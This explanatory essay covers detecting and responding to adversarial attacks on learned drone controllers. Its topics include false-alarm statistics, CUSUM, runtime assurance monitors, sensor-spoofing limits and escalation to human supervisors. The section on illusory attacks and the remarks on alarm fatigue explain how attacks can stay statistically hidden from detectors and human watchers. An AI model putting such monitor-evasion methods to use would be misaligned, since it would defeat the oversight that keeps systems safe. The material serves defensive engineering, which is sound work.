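Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong most times it raises an alarm, if attacks are rare enough. Suppose one flight in 10,000 comes under attack. A detector catches 99% of attacked flights and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. This is a far better detector than the one above, since flagging only 1% of normal ten-minute flights requires an error rate of about one in 790,000 judgments if the errors are independent. In a million flights:

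| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked flights | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal flights | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All flights | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged flights are really under attack, or about 1%. Bayes' rule gives the same result directly:

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{a\,d}{a\,d+(1-a)\,f}=\frac{0.0001\times0.99}{0.0001\times0.99+0.9999\times0.01}\approx 1\%$$

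Here $a$ is the share of flights under attack, $d$ is the share of attacked flights that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of normal flights it flags.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the same figures for a medical test and then applied the rule to break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a detector much more than its ability to catch attacks does. In the drone example, catching all 100 attacks instead of 99 would still leave only about 1% of alarms correct. Reducing false alarms to one normal flight in 10,000 would make about half of the alarms correct, and making 90% of them correct requires a rate of about one in 90,000.

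If half of all flights came under attack, as might happen near a front line, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be right. A manufacturer therefore can't say how trustworthy an alarm is without knowing where the customer will fly.

An alarm that is right only 1% of the time may still be worth acting on. If an unnecessary landing costs $c$ and landing during a real attack saves $b$ on average, landing pays when

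$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

In a made-up example, an unnecessary landing makes a parcel late, which costs 20 dollars, and saving a drone is worth 5,000 dollars. Landing is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 0.4% chance of being real, so the drone should land even when the alarm is almost certainly false. If an unnecessary landing costs 100 dollars, the limit rises to about 2%, and the drone should fly on after an alarm that falls between the two limits. The required accuracy therefore depends on how cheap and safe the fallback is.

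A drone's software can keep following the cost rule however many false alarms occur, but its human supervisor may stop answering its calls. Axelsson cites research on power stations and other plants which suggests that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Axelsson also mentions the old security wisdom that an intruder should try to get past an alarm system during normal operation, because staff who are used to false alarms would probably be lax if it went off.

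*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma on computer networks, where acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting before responding, which a drone can also do, although it keeps moving while it waits.

### Waiting for more evidence

The simplest way to use several judgments is to raise an alarm only after a set number of flags in a row. If each normal moment has an independent 9% chance of a false flag, the chance of seven in a row is $0.09^7$, or about one in 21 million. The drone would then have a false alarm about once in 2,900 ten-minute flights. But one missed moment during an attack resets the count to zero.

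A cumulative sum (CUSUM) avoids the full reset. The earlier example added up disagreements between GPS and the motion sensors. In its general form, the method adds up evidence:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest data, $p_1(x_t)$ is how likely that data would be under attack, and $p_0(x_t)$ is how likely it would be in normal flight. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a limit. When nobody knows $p_1$, engineers can use any score that averages below zero in normal operation and above zero under attack, as *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) does for self-driving vehicles.

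For a detector that flags 91% of attacked moments and 9% of normal ones, the rule reduces to adding one point for each flagged moment and subtracting one for each unflagged moment, with the total never dropping below zero. If the alarm is set at seven points, three flags, a miss and five more flags give totals of 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the alarm goes off at the ninth judgment. The rule of seven in a row would need two more flags.

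The delays in this table are averages, for errors that are independent and an attack that continues until the alarm.

| Rule | False alarms in normal flight | Delay if the detector flags 91% of attacked moments | Delay if it flags only 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough | 710 per flight | 0.08 s | 0.13 s |
| Seven flags in a row | One in about 2,900 flights | 0.79 s | 6.6 s |
| CUSUM, limit of seven points | One in about 1,850 flights | 0.64 s | 1.9 s |

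At 1.5 metres per second, a drone flies about a metre during the CUSUM delay of 0.64 seconds. MonoRace at top speed would cover 18 metres in that time. If the attack is harder to detect, the slow drone flies almost 3 metres before the CUSUM alarm and about 10 metres before there are seven flags in a row.

No rule could do much better than CUSUM here. The statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms have to be very rare, CUSUM comes as close as possible to the shortest worst-case delay, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work. The minimum average delay, counted in judgments, is approximately

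$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

where $\gamma$ is the average number of judgments between false alarms. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different attacked data are from normal data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to false statements by language models, gives an intuitive explanation. Each new observation supplies $D$ units of evidence on average, and the detector needs $\ln\gamma$ units before it can stop.

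In the drone example, $D$ is about 1.9 and $\gamma$ is 7.9 million, whose logarithm is 15.9. The minimum delay is therefore about 8.4 judgments, or 0.64 seconds. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms 1,000 times rarer adds only 3.6 judgments, about a quarter of a second. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes the same trade-off for CUSUM, where the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit while the delay grows only linearly.

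So a detector that is right 91% of the time could reach the target of one false alarm in 8 million judgments, but only if the attack lasts, $D$ is large and the detector's errors are independent.

### Errors that arrive together

The recurrent detector's errors are almost certainly not independent. It judges a window of the last ten steps, so consecutive windows share nine steps. One odd depth image stays in the window for ten judgments and could cause ten false flags in a row, enough to defeat either of the rules above.

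Suppose the detector still flags 9% of normal moments, but after one false flag there is a 90% chance that the next moment gets one too. A ten-minute flight then contains about 71 runs of false flags. About 38 of those runs reach seven flags, so the rule of seven in a row would give about 38 false alarms per flight instead of one in every 2,900 flights.

The window also causes a problem after an attack ends, because it still contains the attack's last images. The attacks in the flight tests lasted only five steps, so a seventh flag in a row could come only after the attack had ended. A warning that late might be useful to an operator who wants to know about the attacker, but it can't prevent the wrong turn.

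In *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*, Khushiyant (2026) looked for damaged propellers rather than attacks, using vibration recordings from 18 real flights of a six-rotor drone. (HEP stands for high-energy physics, the source of the statistical methods.) Twelve of the flights had a chipped blade. The analysis divided the recordings into 1.3-second windows, each sharing half its data with the next.

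At a threshold that caught 80% of the windows from damaged drones, the best method also flagged 20.4% of the windows from healthy ones. Khushiyant calls this acceptable for monitoring where missing a fault is worse than a false alarm. But with a new window every two-thirds of a second, the method would flag about 180 windows in ten minutes of healthy flight.

A majority vote over each whole flight did much better, identifying all 12 damaged flights and wrongly flagging one of the six healthy ones. The drone in the wrongly flagged flight vibrated unusually throughout, so the errors in different windows were not independent. If they had been, a majority of wrong windows in one flight would have been extremely unlikely. A vote over the whole flight also comes too late to help against an attack.

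CUSUM detected the damage in all 12 flights after an average of 15.8 windows. The paper converts this to 21 seconds, although half-overlapping windows would make it about 11. But CUSUM also raised an alarm on every healthy flight. Any CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, so the limit must be high enough that this takes thousands of flights. *QUADFormer* (2024), which presents an attack detector for quadcopters, mentions that CUSUM detectors can give false alarms when a drone maneuvers hard, which is another cause of clustered errors.

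One remedy is to count only judgments that are far enough apart to be nearly independent. For airliners, Joerger and colleagues count 360 effective tests per hour, one every ten seconds. If the same spacing suited the drone, a ten-minute flight would contain 60 independent judgments, and the permitted error rate would rise to one in 60,000. But evidence would accumulate far more slowly. By Lorden's formula, the minimum detection delay would be about 58 seconds, in which the slow drone flies 87 metres. The right spacing for a learned drone detector is unknown and probably changes with the surroundings.

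ArduPilot checks the disagreement in compass, position and velocity, and reacts when two of the three exceed a limit for a full second. The wait filters out brief glitches but has little effect on errors that last several seconds.

### The limit for any detector

Some attacks are hard to detect however long the engineers work on the software, because attacked data look too much like normal data. Total variation distance measures the difference:

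$$d_{TV}=\max_A\big|P_{\text{attack}}(A)-P_{\text{normal}}(A)\big|$$

Here $A$ is any set of readings that a detector might choose to flag. The distance is 0 when attacked and normal data have identical statistics, and 1 when they never overlap. For every detector,

$$\text{false alarm rate}+\text{miss rate}\;\ge\;1-d_{TV}$$

*Generative Diffusion Models for Secure UAV-ISAC with Real-Time Target Tracking* (2026) uses this bound for the opposite purpose, to limit what an eavesdropper can detect in a drone's radio signals.

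Suppose a detector receives one reading, the disagreement between two sensors, and it is small, medium or large.

| Disagreement | Normal flight | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 40% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% |
| Large | 10% | 30% |

Flagging medium and large disagreements produces false alarms in 30% of normal cases and misses 40% of attacks, a sum of 70%. Flagging only large ones reduces false alarms to 10% but misses 70% of attacks, a sum of 80%. The total variation distance between the distributions of disagreements in normal cases and in attacks is 30%, so no rule can bring the sum below 70%. A bigger neural network would not help, because the same disagreement can occur with or without an attack.

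In the experiment by Hickling and colleagues, the detector's two error rates add up to 18%, so by the same bound the distance in the test data must have been at least about 82%. The attack was therefore quite conspicuous statistically, even though a person could hardly see the altered pixels.

The limit depends on the data the detector receives, so more data can improve it. Ten seconds of readings usually separate attacked from normal flight better than one reading, and a second sensor that the attacker can't reach may separate them completely. An attacker tries to keep the whole sequence of readings close to normal.

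### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, studied attackers who accept this restriction from the start. Such an attacker reduces the victim's reward as much as possible while keeping the sequence of observations and actions statistically close to normal:

$$\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_{\text{normal}}\,\|\,\rho_{\nu}\big)\le\varepsilon$$

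Here $\nu$ is the attack, $R$ is the victim's reward, the two $\rho$ terms are the probabilities of each possible sequence without and with the attack, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, sequences with and without the attack are statistically identical, so a detector can only guess.

Their simplest example can be adapted to a drone. Suppose an obstacle is on the left in one-third of flights and on the right in two-thirds. An attacker who always reports the wrong side would reverse these proportions in the reports, and a detector would detect the change given enough flights. The illusory attacker reports the wrong side every time the obstacle is on the left, but only half the time when it is on the right. The reports are then "left" in one-third of flights and "right" in two-thirds, just as they would be without an attack, but they are wrong in two-thirds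 of flights.

Staying hidden limits the attacker, who could otherwise give the drone a false reading every time. The drone would also detect a discrepancy if it had a bumper or another sensor that the attacker did not control. The result therefore supports using protected, independent sensors as well as better detection software, and Franzmeyer and colleagues draw a similar conclusion.

A small but nonzero $\varepsilon$ severely limits the detector. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 for a whole flight, the distance is at most 0.1, and a detector that catches half of the attacks must also flag at least 40% of normal flights.

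Franzmeyer and colleagues tested trained attacks of this kind on four simple simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The victim's detector was trained on normal data and used a CUSUM rule set for 3% false alarms. It caught ordinary attacks almost every time but illusory ones only rarely. Ordinary attacks did more damage than illusory ones when there was no detector, but illusory attacks did the most when the researchers counted every detected attack as harmless.

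Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks. They easily recognized ordinary attacks as suspicious but judged illusory attacks much as they judged normal behavior. The sample is too small to show that there was no difference, but the result gives little reason to expect a supervisor to catch attacks that the software misses.

None of these tasks involved a drone. The attacker also knew how the simulated world responded to actions and could change the victim's observations, within limits, at every step. An attacker outdoors would rarely have that much knowledge and control.

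### What a study of a detector should report

Hickling and colleagues found it hard to compare their detector with others and call for more standardized measures. Blanch, Walter and Liu (2026) describe a useful model from aviation, the offline tests in a draft standard for satellite navigation receivers. These tests cover both integrity (the position is trustworthy) and continuity (the service does not keep stopping), whereas an accuracy score mixes the two.

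For a drone detector, the most useful figure for continuity is the number of false alarms per flight hour, measured with the alarm rule used in service. A rate per moment does not account for how many moments there are, and a rate per flight depends on the length of the flight. A detector with one false alarm in 100 hours interrupts one in 600 ten-minute flights but one in 100 hour-long flights. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* reports the average time between false alarms instead of a rate per document for the same reason.

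Misses should be counted per attack, and an attack should count as caught only if the alarm came early enough to be useful. Judging this requires the detection delay in seconds and the drone's speed. An average delay is not enough, because a few very late alarms may account for most of the crashes. Researchers define delay in several ways. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) contrasts Lorden's definition, which assumes the least favorable data before the change, with a later one that averages over the pre-change data.

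These figures should all come from the same threshold. Khushiyant reports 20.4% false alarms when the method catches 80% of damaged windows, but also says that with 5% false alarms it catches 81% of slight damage and 93% of heavier damage. These results can't both come from the same scores and a single threshold, so a reader can't tell which performance to expect.

A study should also repeat the measurements with attacks the detector has never seen. Detectors often do worse against attackers who know how they work. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* measured how large the difference can be in simulated drone flights. It reports the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked window higher than a random normal one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

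| | Conventional attacks of two kinds | Attacks tuned to stay unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC per window | Nearly 1.0 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Missions completed (98% without an attack) | 59% and 67% | 28–29% |

The tuned attacks were harder to detect and more harmful. Two neural detectors that examined the flight as a whole raised an alarm in only 10% to 15% of flights under these attacks, but in nearly all flights under one of the conventional ones. Testing only the conventional attacks would have made a detector look almost perfect.

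Finally, showing that a detector rarely raises false alarms takes many hours of normal flight. To show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 ten-minute flights, a manufacturer needs about 500 hours of normal flight with no false alarms. Hickling and colleagues collected 15,000 normal samples to train their recurrent detector, which is 19 minutes of flight at one sample per computing cycle. Even if those had been independent test samples and the detector had flagged none of them, the test would only have shown that it causes fewer than about 1.6 false alarms per ten-minute flight.

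## What the drone does after an alarm

Even when a detector raises a correct alarm in time, the drone still needs a safer action than the one it was about to take, and the alarm does not supply one. Hickling and colleagues concede that with their own system "there is no real recourse after detecting the attack at the moment", and they leave finding the correct decision to later research.

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop. That can prevent a crash, but a resilient drone also has to keep its essential functions and recover. In one simulation, a drone without a detector finished 35% of the runs in which it was attacked. If a perfect detector stopped the drone in every attacked run and the drone had no rule for resuming flight, it would crash less often but finish none of those runs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that plan with a learned model of their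 surroundings, says that safe control during operation requires "a backup and switching condition, not simply an alarm".

### Seven responses and what they depend on

| Response | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | A true position or speed, and room to stop | GPS spoofing; an aircraft with fixed wings |
| Land | A true height and clear ground below | Water, roads or crowds below; a false altitude |
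| Return home | A true position and enough battery | GPS spoofing; a long flight without GPS |
| Drop the suspect sensor | Knowledge of which sensor is wrong, and a substitute | The alarm blames the healthy sensor |
| Switch controllers | A second controller without the same weakness | Both controllers receive the same false input |
| Correct the command | A good estimate of the right command | The attacker alters the command after the correction |
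| Call a person | A working link, time and independent information | Jamming; a wall two seconds away |

Hovering is a suitable response to an attack on the depth image, because the drone can hold its position with other sensors. Under GPS spoofing, hovering lets the attacker move the drone. If the false signal shows the drone drifting east, it flies west to correct. The drone also needs room to stop. If the slow guidance drone brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it stops from 1.5 metres per second in under 60 centimetres. MonoRace at top speed would need about 20 metres even if it braked ten times as hard.

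A drone that lands after an alarm needs suitable ground below it. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, from the Abu Dhabi research institute TII, describes a show of 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical fault, as many as 440 of them tried to make emergency landings in the Yarra River, and the operator lost almost 350. The drones apparently followed a landing rule that took no account of what was below them. Landing is also dangerous when the altitude reading is wrong. If the reading is 10 metres too high, a drone that normally slows down for the last few metres will hit the ground at full descent speed. A downward-pointing rangefinder would prevent this, provided the attacker cannot falsify its readings as well.

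Returning home is probably the worst choice under GPS spoofing. If GPS reports a position 500 metres east of the drone's true position, the drone will land 500 metres west of home, where the reading matches home. An attacker who controls the error can therefore choose the landing site. The drone can ignore GPS and rely on its motion sensors, but only for a short time. The small accelerometer error in the earlier example puts the position estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and by 450 metres after five.

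For similar reasons, changing flight mode can be dangerous. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitoring software on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The software warned before risky changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

Before the drone drops a sensor, it has to identify which one is wrong. If GPS and a camera disagree about the drone's position, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. A third source can break the tie if the attacker has interfered with only one of the three. An attacker can also exploit this response by causing a false alarm about the camera, waiting for the drone to drop it, and then spoofing the GPS signal the drone now depends on.

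### Handing over in time

The most developed way of switching controllers is runtime assurance. A learned controller flies the drone while simple software continually checks whether it is about to do something dangerous. If it is, a second controller takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the second controller as deliberately less capable, so that engineers can analyze it and predict what it will do. It only has to keep the drone safe, not finish the delivery.

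Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built such a system for a surveillance drone. It works in five steps:

1. The learned or otherwise unproven controller flies the drone.
2. At a fixed interval, $\Delta$, a decision module works out every state the drone could reach before the next check, whatever the controller does.
3. If any of those states is unsafe, the safe controller takes over.
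4. The safe controller brings the drone into a smaller region, well inside the safe one.
5. The decision module then hands control back.

The switching condition in step 3 is

$$\mathrm{Reach}(s,\Delta)\not\subseteq \phi_{\text{safe}}$$

where $s$ is the drone's current state, $\mathrm{Reach}$ is the set of states it could get to, and $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ is the safe region. The smaller region in step 4 keeps the two controllers from swapping back and forth at the boundary.

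The handover also has to leave the safe controller enough room. Take a drone flying at speed $v$ toward a wall at distance $d$. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates at its maximum rate $a$ until the next check, and the safe controller then brakes at rate $b$. The decision module has to switch as soon as

$$d\le v\Delta+\tfrac12 a\Delta^2+\frac{(v+a\Delta)^2}{2b}$$

With checks every 0.15 seconds and $a$ and $b$ both at 2 metres per second squared, the slow drone has to switch to the safe controller about 1.1 metres from the wall. With both at 20, MonoRace at top speed would have to switch about 28 metres away. That is almost the width of the hall it raced in, so the safe controller would be flying the drone most of the time.

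The decision module reacts to the approaching wall in the same way whether the cause is an adversarial perturbation, a weak motor or poor training. It therefore doesn't have to distinguish an attack from an ordinary anomaly, which is the hardest part of detection. But the rule for handing control back doesn't depend on the cause either. If the attack continues, the learned controller may steer toward the wall again, and the cycle could repeat until the battery runs low. Desai and colleagues gave their drone a separate safeguard that lands it before the battery gets dangerously low.

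A fallback should also end somewhere the drone can stay. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), a paper on flight planning for urban air traffic, calls this a backup set, meaning a set of safe states in which the backup controller can keep the aircraft forever. The planner accepts a route only if the aircraft can leave it at a chosen moment and safely reach such a set. Under a strict reading of this definition, a quadcopter's only backup set is a safe place on the ground, because hovering eventually drains the battery.

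Runtime assurance has been used in flight on real aircraft. Desai and colleagues tested a runtime assurance system in simulation and on a small commercial drone. They report that it kept the drone safe even when they put faults into the main controller. However, their case study had no wind, the obstacles stood still, and the software had the location of every obstacle. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a related system in an F-16 fighter jet blended the human pilot's commands with safe ones to enforce limits on altitude, acceleration and location, while changing the pilot's commands as little as possible.

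### A drone beside a no-fly zone

The decision module above accounts for everything the drone could do, which can make it very cautious. The monitor in *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) instead predicts where the drone is likely to go and intervenes when the estimated risk of entering a forbidden area exceeds 5%.

In the simulation, a drone flies in a straight line while wind pushes it sideways. It estimates its position by matching camera images to stored aerial photographs, which is harder when there are clouds. GPS is more accurate but uses scarce energy, so the monitor triggers a GPS reading only when the camera-based estimate suggests danger.

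| Time step | Position estimate from | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Camera | 0.1% | Continue |
| 13, after a gust | Camera | 1.9% | Continue |
| 14 | Camera | 2.0% | Continue |
| 15, after another gust | Camera | 30.9% | Get a GPS reading |
| 15 | Camera and GPS | 1.9% | Continue |
| 16 | Camera | 27.5% | Get a GPS reading |
| 16 | Camera and GPS | 34.1% | Change course |
| 17 | Camera | 2.1% | Continue |

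The drone changed course here, but Duracz and colleagues suggest that a monitor could also switch from a learned controller to a safe one. Their software can underestimate the risk because it divides the map into tiles and uses only the probability for the most likely forbidden tile, instead of adding the probabilities for all forbidden tiles. If ten forbidden tiles each had a 4% chance of containing the drone at the same moment, the total risk would be 40%, but the monitor would record 4% and let the drone continue.

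GPS spoofing would be a more serious problem. The monitor treats GPS as almost certainly correct, so one reassuring GPS reading at step 15 was enough to cancel the camera's warning. A spoofer could fake another such reading at step 16, and the drone would fly on into the forbidden area. The monitor was designed to handle wind and clouds, and the simulation did not include an attacker.

### When the monitor receives false readings

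Runtime assurance fails if the monitor relies on readings the attacker controls. The slow drone in the wall example has to switch at 1.1 metres. Taken literally, the attack formula of Hickling and colleagues allows an error of up to 7.8 metres in the depth image. A monitor using that image could therefore detect plenty of free space until the drone crashed. Desai and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the software estimating the drone's state was trustworthy and accurate.

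Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, works out when that assumption can be relaxed. The proof concerns learned controllers in mobile phone networks, and a drone's more complicated motion would need its own analysis, but the main idea carries over. If an attacker can corrupt any $q$ measurements, the remaining ones must still determine whether the system is safe after the removal of any $2q$. For sensors that each measure the drone's position directly, this means

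$$n\ge 2q+1$$

where $n$ is the number of sensors. Three are enough if the attacker can corrupt one, and five if the attacker can corrupt two.

If a drone has only two sensors, GPS might put it 50 metres inside its permitted area while the camera puts it 5 metres outside, and either reading could be false. Al-Eryani proves that in this case every monitor must sometimes interrupt a safe flight or miss a dangerous one. The most cautious option is to trigger the fallback whenever any position consistent with the readings would be dangerous. This keeps the drone safe, but an attacker can then trigger the fallback by making the readings disagree near a boundary.

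The requirement is easier to meet because the monitor doesn't need the drone's full state, only which side of the safety boundary the drone is on. If sensors that the attacker cannot reach are enough to determine this, it doesn't matter how many of the other sensors give false readings. For a drone maker, one well-protected sensor that measures distance to the ground or to obstacles may be more useful than several exposed ones.

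### Assuming the worst about the traffic

A delivery drone in busy airspace has to keep clear of other drones, even when satellite positioning is unreliable. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares two ways of protecting a learned policy for this task. The policy, trained only with accurate positions, chose once a second whether the drone should slow down, hold its speed or speed up along a fixed route.

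Both methods first estimate the worst traffic situation that the readings allow. If each reported position could be off by 42 metres along each axis, two drones could be up to 84 metres closer than they appear. *Action filtering* lets the policy choose an action as usual, then replaces that action if a hand-written safety rule rejects it for the worst case. *Observation filtering* gives the policy the worst case as its input and carries out the action it chooses.

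The tests simulated about 65 drones per episode, with 100 episodes for each setting. An adversary chose position errors that made the drones seem safely apart. The table gives the average number of near collisions per episode, counting any approach within 100 metres. The filter assumed errors of up to 42 metres throughout.

| Largest position error along each axis | No filter | Observation filter |
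|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over the tested levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Observation filtering cut near collisions by about 90%, while action filtering made almost no difference. According to Zongo and Wei, the action filter's safety rule covers only the next second, so overriding single actions disrupts the longer sequences of speed changes that the policy has learned for resolving conflicts. They don't rule out action filters, since a rule trained together with the policy might do better, and a hand-written one can offer a formal guarantee that observation filtering lacks.

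With accurate positions, the filter seems to do some harm. Near collisions rose from two in 100 episodes without it to eight with it, though the difference could partly be chance. If the difference is real, leaving the filter on permanently is worthwhile only where positions are bad more than about a fifth of the time. Elsewhere, a detector could turn the filter on when the signal deteriorates. A false alarm would then do little harm, since the drone would only fly more cautiously for a while.

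The filter also needs a realistic limit on the error. With a limit of 6 metres, it gave little protection once the real errors reached 15 metres. It also relies on the drones' headings, and an attacker who could alter those might make a head-on approach look like a harmless crossing. All the tests took place in an air traffic simulator.

### Choosing among several policies

A drone can also carry several learned policies and use whichever copes best with the current attack. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, gave a simulated drone one standard policy and four robust ones. Each robust policy had trained against an adversary that controlled 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of every action.

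The drone chooses among them by discounted Thompson sampling, a method for picking the best option when the best option may change. For each policy $k$, the software keeps a count of successes, $S_k$, and failures, $F_k$. It draws a random number for each policy from a beta distribution,

$$\theta_k\sim \mathrm{Beta}(S_k+a_0,\;F_k+b_0)$$

and flies with the policy that has the highest number. The constants $a_0$ and $b_0$ are starting values. Policies with good records usually win the draw, but one with few recent results has a wide distribution and sometimes wins too, which gives it another trial. After each step, the software multiplies the old counts by 0.8 before adding the new result, so only about the last five results carry much weight.

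Success here means an attack hardly changes the future reward predicted by the policy's critic network. This measure is convenient in simulation, where the software has both the true and the altered observation. A drone under attack has only the altered one, so it would presumably have to compare the critic's predictions with a record of normal flights.

Panda and Guo tested the method over 100 episodes with four moving obstacles and strong gradient attacks. Average reward rose by 50%, and about 5% more paths were free of conflicts than with adversarial training and 10% more than with another robust method. However, the number of conflicts varied less with adversarial training. The 30% policy also scored best at most attack strengths, so some of the improvement may come from that policy rather than from switching.

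The drone also did well under position spoofing, which its policies had not been trained for, but the spoofing was mild. The false positions were off by 0.04 to 0.06 units, while the training course was about 13 units long. That is equivalent to an error of about 4 metres on a one-kilometre course.

Panda and Guo call their system antifragile, meaning that it improves under attack. Their proof is unconvincing because it differentiates both sides of an inequality, which is not generally valid, since one quantity can stay larger than another while falling. The simulations do support the weaker claim that switching policies helps. However, trying out policies in flight is risky near an obstacle, and the method has not been flown on a real aircraft.

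### Repairing an altered command

*ASGARD* deals with an attacker who overwrites commands in the drone's memory after the policy has produced them. Its designers, Mohsen Salehi and Karthik Pattabiraman of the University of British Columbia, put a small neural network called a monitor between the policy and the motors. While the monitors above switch to another controller, this one replaces every command with its estimate of the policy's original command. If a command wasn't altered, the estimate ideally matches it.

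ASGARD uses the same teacher-student training as ARMOR. In flight, an encoder network compresses the last 80 steps of the drone's motion and commands into 15 numbers. The policy uses these numbers to choose four commands for pitch, roll, thrust and overall speed (called gain). The monitor receives the same 15 numbers, the four commands, which may have been altered, and a prediction of where the drone should be next.

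The researchers compared it with an ordinary reinforcement-learning controller and with ARMOR, which they retrained for these attacks. A mission succeeded if the drone got within 5 metres of its target without crashing or running out of time.

| Altered command | Ordinary controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18% | 25% | 95% |
| Roll | 19% | 23% | 94% |
| Thrust | 61% | 68% | 97% |
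| Gain | 64% | 85% | 94% |
| Average of the four | 40.5% | 50% | 95% |
| All four at once | 0% | 0% | 67% |

With one altered command, the ordinary controller crashed in 47% of missions, ARMOR in 36.5% and ASGARD in none. With all four altered, the ordinary controller and ARMOR crashed in every mission. ASGARD crashed in 10%, and in another 23% it neither crashed nor reached its target. The combined attack changed most of the commands by much less than the single attacks did, so it was not just the four single attacks added together.

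ASGARD also handled attacks it had not trained on fairly well. After training only on altered pitch commands, it completed 77% of missions under the other three attacks, compared with 49% for ARMOR. After training only on gain attacks, it completed 74%, compared with 31% for ARMOR, but its success rate under pitch attacks was only 44%. When an attack on the roll command grew slowly, ASGARD completed every mission and ARMOR completed none.

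These results depend on the strong assumption that an attacker cannot change the encoder, policy or monitor, which all sit in read-only memory. The commands, including the monitor's corrected commands on their way to the motors, have to be in writable memory because they change at every step. An attacker who could overwrite the corrected commands would defeat the system. The monitor shortens the time available for such an attack but does not remove it. ASGARD also assumes that the drone's sensors are sound.

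A simpler solution may be to replace the monitor with a second copy of the policy. The monitor learns to reproduce the policy's original command, but it already receives the 15 numbers from which the policy calculated it, so a copy could apparently recalculate the command exactly. The researchers did not test this option or policies trained specifically against altered actions, like the ones Panda and Guo used.

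All of ASGARD's tests used one model of quadcopter in a simulator, and its designers leave real aircraft for later work. So none of the three recent systems has been shown to rescue a real drone from an attack.

### Asking a person only when in doubt

A drone can also hand a difficult decision to its supervisor. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) describes a drone that normally acts alone but lowers its own autonomy when its vision software becomes unreliable. The University of Notre Dame researchers developed the idea for drones that search for people in rivers.

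The vision software gives each possible sighting a confidence score. Separate software estimates whether that score deserves trust, based on how uncertain the network is and how much the current scene differs from its training images. Three rules then determine what happens:

- If confidence is high and the software seems reliable, the drone starts following the person and notifies the operator.
- If confidence is high but the software seems unreliable, the drone sends an urgent request for permission.
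- If confidence is moderate, the drone sends a less urgent alert and continues its current task.

In one example, the drone detects a possible person with a confidence of 0.43, just above a threshold of 0.4. A fixed threshold would let the drone decide without the operator. But there is snow on the ground, and the training images contained very little snow, so the drone refers the sighting to the operator, who can confirm it, reject it or request more images.

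This proposal is untested, and Abraham and colleagues limit it to decisions for which a person has enough time. They discuss the fatal Uber crash of 2018 as an example of failed perception. The car's software detected a woman six seconds before impact and classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. It determined that emergency braking was needed only 1.3 seconds before impact, and it was not designed to alert the driver. An alert then would probably have been too late, since drivers take about 1.5 seconds to brake for something unexpected. The changing classifications had indicated uncertainty earlier, and an alert based on them might have given the driver enough time.

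Attacks are harder to handle than snow for a drone that asks its operator for help when it is unsure. An adversarial perturbation can make the drone's network give a wrong answer with high confidence in a scene that looks familiar, so the drone may never ask. An attacker could also cause so many doubtful sightings that the operator stops reading the requests, or jam the link so that none arrive. The drone therefore needs a default action for when no answer comes. If waiting would be dangerous, it should start that action before waiting for an answer, because a drone that is already hovering safely can give the operator minutes rather than seconds to respond.

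A supervisor who has not been following the flight also has to understand the situation before deciding. A useful request might read: "GPS and camera disagree by 80 metres. GPS: over the canal. Camera: over the car park. Hovering by camera. Will land in car park in 40 seconds. Approve, move or keep hovering?" That takes roughly eight seconds to read at about four words a second. It gives the disagreement, the current action, the deadline and the default, so the supervisor does not have to search for them.

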